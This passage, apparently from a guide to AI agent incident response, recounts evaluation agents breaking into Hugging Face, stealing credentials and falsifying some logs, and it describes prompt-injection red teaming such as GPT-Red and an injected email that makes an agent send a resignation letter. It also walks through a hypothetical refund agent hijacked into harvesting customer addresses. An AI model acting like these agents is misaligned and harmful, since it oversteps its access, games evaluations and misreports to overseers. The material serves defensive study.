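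The number of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI let the three researchers examine its records.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 17,000 events | Entries in the attackers' log that Hugging Face had analysed by 16 July | Hugging Face |
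| About 17,600 actions | Actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed for 9–13 July, in about 6,280 groups | Schneier |
| More than 70,000 messages and files | Traffic on the main message board, 8–13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that used the board | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 agents | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |

Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions covers only those it could recover, so the true total may be higher. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the count down by day. More than 40% of the actions (7,677) took place on Saturday 11 July, so a responder reading logs by hand could probably have done little that weekend.

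### How Hugging Face detected the attack and recovered

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system uses a language model to triage security alerts, separating signs of a real attack from harmless events. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. This mattered because, according to Rob Lee, writing for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, the agents' first probes each fell below the level at which staff would normally escalate an alert.

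Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but probably late. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July, the agents had been taking credentials for about two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend response had been too slow.

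Containing the attack was also difficult because, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents rebuilt their access through new routes whenever defenders closed one. Responders could not have caught up by blocking routes one at a time. Hugging Face instead closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, removed their access across the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

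Lee says the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images, copies of a machine's software stored before the attack. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code around the systems, and responders could not tell these from rootkits, the hidden programs intruders use to keep control of a machine. By replacing suspect machines, they avoided having to identify each file. A post-mortem for security chiefs by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists replacing credentials in bulk and designing infrastructure to be replaceable among the measures that worked.

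Hugging Face also used language models to work out what the intruding agents had done. Analysis agents read the whole log of more than 17,000 events, put them in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The speed mattered because a stolen credential stays dangerous until someone discovers the theft and revokes it.

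There are two reasons for caution about this success. First, much of the evidence came from the attackers' own logs, which responders retrieved from the third-party computer while stopping the attack. Another intruder might leave nothing as useful. Second, Hugging Face has not published a comparison of the models' reconstruction with one made by people. Wijk and colleagues, who also relied on AI agents to read their records, call those agents "often-unreliable". Replacing credentials as a precaution gives some protection against the models' errors, because it covers credentials that the analysis may have missed.

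New credentials stop further access, but recovery could not undo the agents' copying of private code repositories, whose contents had already left the company. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. According to its timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmarks, so Lee's summary that they took no user data slightly understates the intrusion.

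### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models hosted by their developers, but the developers' safety systems blocked the work. Reconstructing an attack requires submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. A safety filter cannot reliably distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one from the text alone, even if the sender explains the situation, because an attacker could give the same explanation.

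The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where the commercial providers' filters did not apply. This also kept the live credentials in the logs from leaving the company. According to the technical timeline that Schneier quotes, open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, later helped decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

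At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It pointed out that its investigators had to obey a usage policy while the attackers did not. But it also wrote that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing the experience on to the providers. That position is sensible, because a filter that refuses to help write an attack can prevent much harm, and weakening it for everyone would help attackers too. In this case, though, another company's preventive control hindered Hugging Face's recovery.

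Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. A team would want to check that the model accepts real attack logs, can handle thousands of events, and reaches the right conclusions about a past incident whose course is already known. The team also needs enough computing power to run the model where the attacker cannot reach it. Lee makes a similar recommendation, arguing that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model the team has tested.

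Some developers also give verified defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the attack. This suits companies that cannot afford to run a large model, such as our online shop, which could also pay a security firm to keep one ready. But a company has to arrange such access in advance, and its logs still go to an outside provider, which in Hugging Face's case was OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack.

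### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI read about the intrusion in Hugging Face's disclosure. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

An alert about a different target, OpenAI's own research network, led the company to its agents. By 19 July, agents were attacking that network, and at 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. The alert worked, but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, which is a long time when agents act at machine speed. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service and gained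 administrator control of a research cluster.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same account on the outside service. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

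OpenAI found the problem 11 days after the first renewed internet access on 8 July, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week. Hugging Face could recover without knowing who the attacker was, because it could revoke a stolen credential whether the attacker was a criminal group or AI agents in another company's test. Identifying the attacker mattered more for stopping the source, since only OpenAI could shut its agents down.

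On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked new runs of the evaluation. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July it found another version still running. To switch off a failing agent, an organisation evidently needs an accurate list of where the agent's copies are.

OpenAI's subsequent changes address the gaps in its response as well as the sandbox. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training with rewards and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has published no results on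 how well staff follow these rules.

### What one case can support

These agents differ from those most companies use. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, removed safeguards and let them work for unusually long periods. In tests after the incident, it found that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The refund agent is very unlikely to behave like this on its own. Still, a low rate of misconduct is less reassuring when agents can share what they find. In July, one agent found the 14 user credentials and made them available to hundreds of others.

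The agents' aims also differed from those of ordinary criminals. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents already had an answer they could submit but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Nothing suggests that they wanted to extort money or destroy data, so we can learn little from this case about recovering from an attacker who deletes backups or publishes stolen data.

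Most of the evidence comes from organisations with something at stake. OpenAI has a reputation to protect and may face legal liability. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so its advice to keep an open-weight model ready also suits its business. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in July with OpenAI's much thinner update, although OpenAI published far more in August.

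Wijk and colleagues provide a partial check on OpenAI's account. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. They took no payment, but accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They focused on 7–13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response or the incidents in training, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened with the May warnings. I give that part more credit than a typical company statement, because OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it missed the warnings.

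The two investigations also differ on how far to trust the agents' records. OpenAI says that attempts to tamper with the records did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. The broad sequence of events is still well established because it doesn't depend on those records alone. Each company had found the same stolen credentials and outside account before they compared findings.

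A single case cannot show how much difference each measure made, because the responders used all their measures together and nobody can rerun the weekend with faster paging or without the language models. It also cannot show how common such incidents are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misconduct by leading developers' agents, such as defying users' wishes, escaping from tests and fabricating results. These cases make it hard to dismiss the July intrusion as a freak event, but we cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many agents were running. Experts on a SANS panel disagreed about how much the incident changes for defenders. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own, fairly modest view that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses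 more damaging, because agents can try more paths and replace failed ones faster.

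## How can threats to an agent be anticipated?

The shop's staff can work out in advance what a malicious email might achieve, even though they cannot know how it will be worded. The usual method is threat modelling, in which staff list what they need to protect and how an attacker could reach it, then decide what to watch for and how they will respond.

### A threat model for the refund agent

They begin by listing the assets, meaning anything whose loss would hurt the shop or its customers. Money and customers' addresses are obvious assets. The agent's memory is also one, because a single false note in it can affect hundreds of later cases.

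Next they look for entry points, the places where outside text can reach the model. These include emails, attachments and the order database, which holds delivery instructions typed by customers. A fraudster could place an order with a hostile instruction in the delivery field, then complain a month later in an email that contains nothing suspicious.

Staff then ask what an attacker would want to do with each asset, and which of the agent's tools could be used to do it. The answers give them a list of unsafe actions. Each action needs a warning sign that the shop can observe and a response that somebody has the authority to carry out.

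| Asset and threat | Entry point | Unsafe action | Warning sign | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: a fraudster seeks refunds for undamaged goods | Email | The agent pays several refunds after reading one email | Two or more refunds linked to the same email | Hold further refunds; the supervisor reads the email |
| Addresses: a thief seeks customer data | Delivery instructions in the order database | The agent puts other customers' details in a reply | A draft reply contains someone else's address | Stop outgoing mail; replace the database key; list the records the agent read |
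| Memory: a fraudster prepares the ground for later claims | Complaint text that the agent summarises in its notes | The agent saves a false policy | A note mentions approvals or refund limits | Delete the note; review every refund since its date |
| Control over large refunds: the agent oversteps while clearing its queue | A configuration file that contains an administrator's key | The agent approves its own refund | An approval when no supervisor is working | Stop the agent; revoke the key |

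Staff can't prepare equally for everything, so they should start with harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of addresses. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people with a plausible story. Colleagues who have dealt with dishonest complaints by phone can therefore help write example attacks.

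### Attack catalogues and hazard analysis

A small team will mostly think of attacks it has already heard about, and a catalogue can lengthen the list. One such catalogue is *ATLAS* (2026) from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. The July 2026 version lists techniques for achieving 16 tactics, which are aims an attacker pursues along the way, such as reconnaissance, persistence and exfiltration (stealing data). MITRE labels the techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps readers decide what to deal with first. For example, it labels reading a company's technical blog to learn how it uses AI as feasible, and collecting public models and datasets to prepare an attack as realized.

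Staff can go through the tactics and ask what each would look like at the shop. When they consider reconnaissance, they might realise that a fraudster could learn from a blog post which model handles the shop's refunds, and then practise on that model. Such practice falls under "AI attack staging". MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it difficult to counter, and the shop would see no warning sign of that offline work.

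Catalogues also lag behind attackers. In February, MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the attacks onto ATLAS to find chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely, and discovered seven new techniques in the process. It has since moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE has begun publishing rapid reports on new incidents. A threat model built on the older catalogue would omit these additions unless staff had thought of them independently.

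A list of attacks also doesn't help much with anticipating accidents. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 that reached the media were unintentional. Those cases predate today's agents, and journalists may hear of accidents more often than attacks, so the share could be quite different now. The shop still needs a way to look for accidents.

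Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles, works backwards from the harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, or system states, that can lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback returns. In the third step they identify the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe, and in the fourth they trace how those circumstances could arise.

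At the shop, the supervisor directs the agent, and the agent directs the payment service. Suppose a customer whose kettle arrived broken emails the shop and also asks her bank to reverse the £40 payment. The bank returns her money. The agent then reads her honest complaint, finds the order and refunds another £40. The bank, the agent and the payment service have all worked as intended, but the shop has paid twice because nobody arranged for the agent to be told about bank reversals. STPA exposes this kind of missing feedback. Analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for eight hazards of advanced AI. In this case, the agent must not refund a payment that a bank has already reversed.

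An analyst using ATLAS would not have found the double refund. But an analyst using STPA can write down "the agent pays on a false complaint" without realising that a fraudster might hide the instruction in a photograph of a kettle. It makes sense to use STPA to identify the outcomes to prevent and ATLAS to work out how someone could cause them.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools. Its example is a calendar agent that moves clashing meetings and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room, and its email reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues. The team asked what each person stood to lose, and from that derived a rule that no email may contain event details that are private from its recipient. A program outside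 the model would enforce the rule.

Doshi and colleagues checked the design with software that works through every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It found leaks without the rules and none with them. That result depends on every piece of data carrying a correct privacy label, and the team had not yet built the program that enforces the rules for a real agent. They also did not test whether STPA finds more hazards than a careful team would without it.

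### OpenAI's automated attacker

Another way to find weaknesses is red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own system before others do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming. ChatGPT Atlas, which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had found the draft in an email or on a web page. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and the model revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its model will find weaknesses before they do.

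In one case, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks that succeed against the current one. It also studies records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other safeguards. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users.

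OpenAI did not publish success rates from before or after that update, the number of attacks it had found, or how long the fixes took. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) gives much more detail about OpenAI's later, more general attacker, also called GPT-Red. The attacker may alter one tool result, such as the body of an email, or a small set of unprivileged files. It earns a reward only if its final attack stays within those limits and achieves a set goal, such as sending out private data. Without this rule, GPT-Red could succeed by editing things that no real attacker could reach.

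The defending models train at the same time as the attacker. OpenAI rewards them for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they gain little by refusing everything. In early trials with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many models with different weaknesses.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios in a copy of the Gray Swan contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human contestants broke 13%. Practice against the target probably explains part of this lead. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, roughly matched people with only one attempt and did much better once it could query the target.

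GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, for which an AI agent sets prices and orders stock. It rehearsed in a simulation, then sent the live agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from an administrator. The false notice from the shop's management relies on much the same trick. GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item reduced to $0.50 and achieved its other two goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are being tested.

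OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The hardest tests used GPT-Red's strongest attacks, along with types of task, such as coding, that OpenAI had left out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in those tests. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, but the range is a more realistic guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks than its near-zero failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections.

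The tests left out safeguards outside the model, so products may resist attacks better than these figures suggest. But GPT-Red could usually tamper with only one place, which rules out attacks such as a fraudster sending two emails that are harmful only in combination. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. It is also unclear how many real attacks the fixes prevented, because nobody knows which weaknesses outsiders would have found.

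The shop cannot afford to train its own GPT-Red, but its staff could use the same method. They could connect a copy of the refund agent to a dummy payment service, then have a language model write hostile emails and revise them after each failure. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's partners have written starter scripts for injection tests on company chatbots and plan to release them publicly.

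### Capability tests as warnings

Attackers can also use AI to break into the network around an agent, including the mail server and the database. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far current models can carry such an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

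In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower involves the computers that run industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish reliably between success rates of 30% and 60%, but one completed attempt shows that a model can finish a range.

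The models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but cannot be sure about well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

The shop's chance of losing its network also depends on how many people have access to such a model, how many of them want to attack shops, and how often they would get in to begin with. A success rate of 6 in 10 on the range is therefore not a forecast that the shop has a 60% chance of losing its network. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial with 157 participants that AISI commissioned, describes a significant gap in knowledge about how the growing risk is distributed among attackers, particularly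 those below expert level.

Extending the trend also takes judgement. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and estimates the length that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more on which to judge them. It warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says current cyber capabilities continue a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected jump. The disagreement matters less to a defender than it may seem, because if either rate continued for a year, task length would grow almost threefold even at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster.

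AISI recommends the basics, including installing security updates promptly, controlling access strictly and keeping thorough logs. It also acted on its own findings by having staff use advanced models over two weeks to search a staging copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several real ones. A company can decide in advance how it will respond to a test result. For example, the shop might agree to install security updates within two days instead of two weeks once any widely available model can finish a range like The Last Ones.

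### Rehearsals and near misses

People have to carry out the prepared responses, often at night and with incomplete information. They can practise in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through an invented incident. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held with companies, government bodies and international partners. Participants examined how they would handle a multi-stage AI incident and what information they could share. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together.

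Brennen, whose slides are among the material from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies. In one of its 60-minute role-play exercises, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while a video with serious political consequences is being examined. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because understanding a failure can take weeks. The shop's plan might let the agent draft refunds but not pay them until staff find the cause.

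There is little evidence that such exercises improve the response to a real incident. CISA describes their aims and participants, but neither it nor Brennen gives any measure of whether people responded faster or better afterwards. A convincing study would compare how similar teams, some rehearsed and some not, handle the same surprise incident. The exercises may still be worth an hour of staff time because they can reveal, for example, that two people each thought the other could switch off the agent.

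A practical drill produces firmer evidence, at least about one organisation. If the supervisor actually revokes the agent's database key on a quiet day, the shop learns how long this takes and whether it stops the website from working.

People can learn similar lessons from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the supervisor notices thirty addresses in a draft reply and deletes the draft. If she tells nobody, another shop with the same software may discover the flaw only after a theft. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum presentation at the NIST workshop, treats this kind of sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting, by contrast, is a formal notice to an authority after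 something has gone wrong.

The Forum advises against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. Companies that fear this will probably keep near misses to themselves. The Forum also warns governments not to treat a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. Its members would bear many of the reporting duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The second warning is still hard to dispute, because telling a regulator about the stolen addresses doesn't revoke the agent's key.

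### Unforeseen attacks and ignored warnings

Staff can prepare for some attacks that nobody has imagined yet if they have thought of the harm those attacks would cause. The rule that holds further refunds after two from the same email works whether the malicious instruction arrived as text, in a photograph or by a method not yet listed in ATLAS. The threat model fails when it omits the harm. If staff never considered that the agent might promise customers compensation in writing, they will have no warning sign or response prepared when it does.

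Warnings also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion showed. False alarms make people more likely to ignore warnings. Suppose one email in 10,000 is malicious, and a warning sign appears with 95% of malicious emails and 1% of honest ones. In 10,000 emails, the sign will appear with about 100 honest ones and probably with the malicious one, so roughly 99% of alerts will be false. A supervisor who has to stop all refunds for each alert will soon start ignoring them. Holding a single refund for ten minutes while someone reads the email is easy enough to do every time. The shop can keep the full stop for stronger signs, such as an approval from an administrator's account at 3 a.m., when the administrator is asleep, and let whoever is on duty order it without first proving that an attack is under way.

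## How is a failing agent noticed and stopped?

At 02:10 on a Sunday, while the supervisor is asleep, the refund agent opens a complaint about a late parcel and looks up the order. A fraudster has used the order's delivery field to tell the agent to collect customers' addresses and email them to him. The shop's losses now depend on how soon someone notices that the agent has gone wrong and whether that person can stop it.

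### From the first signal to the stop

The first sign is in the database's log, which shows that the agent's key opened 400 customer records in a minute. The agent's notes on the case mention only one order. Staff can trust the log more than the notes because the agent can't change the log. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga similarly advises keeping logs out of the agent's reach and treating its account of its own work as an unverified claim.

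A small program compares the log with the agent's allowed scope. When staff set up the agent, they wrote down that no complaint requires more than five customer records. Four hundred records is far above this limit, so at 02:11 the program holds all outgoing replies until a person has read them. It can do this without recognising the malicious instruction. Ordinary network monitoring would probably have missed the problem, since every request carried a valid key. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop saw the same gap and wanted monitoring to cover agents' reasoning too.

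The agent's email has not gone out, so it looks for another way to send the addresses. At 02:13 it finds a key labelled "mail administrator" in a shared folder and tries it. The key is a decoy, which security staff call a canary. It opens nothing, and nobody at the shop has a reason to use it, so any attempt sends an alert that wakes the supervisor. If curious employees set off the decoy twice a year and a misbehaving agent does so once, one alert in three is real, compared with about one in a hundred for the weak warning sign in the previous section. But a decoy catches only an agent that goes exploring, so it would miss one that pays ten false refunds with its own key.

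At 02:15 the supervisor revokes the agent's keys to the database, the mail server and the payment service. She then stops its running tasks and freezes those still waiting. The agent was opening 400 records a minute, so it has opened about 2,000 by now. It would have opened 12,000 if she had taken half an hour. The addresses have probably not left the shop, because the program held the replies.

She leaves the agent's memory and machine as they are, because wiping them would destroy evidence. She copies the logs, the memory, the agent's instructions and the model's version number. She also keeps a record of the actions the controls blocked, which shows what the agent was trying to do. She needs these records because the agent may behave differently if someone replays the email on Monday. The copies contain customers' addresses, and National Law Review advises companies to work out before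 an incident how to preserve such evidence while meeting their privacy and data-retention duties.

### Why stopping one machine is not enough

A tired supervisor might instead have switched off the machine on which the agent runs. That would have left a good deal still going:

| Service | What can continue after the machine stops | What staff need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The service automatically starts a replacement copy of the agent | Disable the agent's account and block new copies |
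| Database | Someone uses a stolen copy of the agent's key from another machine | Revoke the key and end open sessions |
| Mail | A forwarding rule sends customers' messages to an outside address | Delete the rule and revoke the mail key |
| Payments | Refunds wait in a queue for the morning | Cancel the queue and revoke the payment key |

Revoking an agent's key may not cut off its access at once. Many services exchange a key for a temporary pass that works until it expires. If an agent obtains a one-hour pass at 02:14 and staff revoke the key at 02:15, the pass remains valid until 03:14 unless they also end the session.

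The workshop's participants discussed "authorization-scoped containment", in which responders work through a list of everything the agent is allowed to do and shut off each item. This requires an accurate list and separate keys for the agent. If a website shares the agent's database key, for example, revoking that key takes the website down too. Saul (2026), who heads Amazon Web Services' incident response team, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that the customers who respond fastest had prepared in three areas: the identities their software uses, the records it produces, and decisions about containment. Amazon has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells services for all three, but Saul's team also handles such incidents around the clock.

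Staff can check the plan with a stand-down drill, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls it. They order the agent to stop, then confirm that it can no longer reach any system and has no work still running. The article recommends doing this while agents are working as a team, since a test of one agent may miss what several can do together. At the shop, the drill would include the second agent, which orders stock based on the refund agent's notes.

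### The ten federal practices

Incident response was an established discipline long before AI agents, and NIST first published its general guide, SP 800-61, in 2004. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that earlier versions helped organisations set up a separate response function. The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (NIST, 2025), advises organisations to build incident response into all their management of cyber risk. The guide covers cybersecurity incidents, so it applies better to the fraudster than to an agent that oversteps on its own.

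NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to MeriTalk, the report warns that response methods designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 and may also update its logging guidance.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA released a separate set of ten voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires. The table lists the practices with examples. The examples for the later stages come from National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

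| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Allow network access only to approved addresses; use infrastructure once and discard it |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Score the severity of incidents; run drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Define each agent's scope; watch the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network; place canaries |
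| Detect | 4. Validated and secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped logs and refused actions; have people verify the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Stop the affected agents; pause similar ones; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment checks before restart | Rebuild from verified copies; test every control |
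| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Send their responders timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notice to government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Public information | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Much of this is standard security work. The new element is the agencies' low confidence that any barrier will hold. They advise developers to design controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The two escape routes they emphasize are copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running a model where nobody monitors it.

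The practices centre on control incidents, in which an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise the operator's policies or controls that set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. These policies and controls can be implicit, so the agent that borrows an administrator's key may cause a control incident even if nobody had told it not to. A control incident need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. A near miss must have carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies have not settled how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and they list severity scores as future work.

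The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA specifically mentions unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face fit that description. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. National Law Review predicts that courts and customers will use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a supplier to the shop may have reason to follow them even though they are voluntary.

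The agencies also caution developers against relying on AI monitors alone, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Many monitors are language models that read what an agent writes, and that text can mislead them much as a customer's email can mislead the refund agent. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models in tests, because people cannot read that much data. It seems sensible to have AI read everything and people check the facts on which a decision depends. For investigating a failure afterwards, the agencies suggest cross-checking with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the failing model's blind spots.

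### Rules for shutdown and restart

Developers who follow the sixth practice write shutdown policies in advance for unintended activity by an agent, failures of the controls around it, and outages of its monitors or tampering with them. The agent therefore stops when its monitor fails, even if it has done nothing wrong. At the shop, the payment service would refuse the agent's refunds whenever the refund log stopped recording. A full disk would sometimes stop the log and delay honest customers' refunds, but an attacker could not get unrecorded refunds by disabling the log.

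For severe incidents, the agencies favour automatically shutting down the affected agents and pausing similar ones, which may have the same fault. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown when a problem is severe, while Anthropic is concentrating on testing whether its AI monitors can detect sabotage. Each approach depends on the other, because automatic shutdown needs a reliable alert to trigger it.

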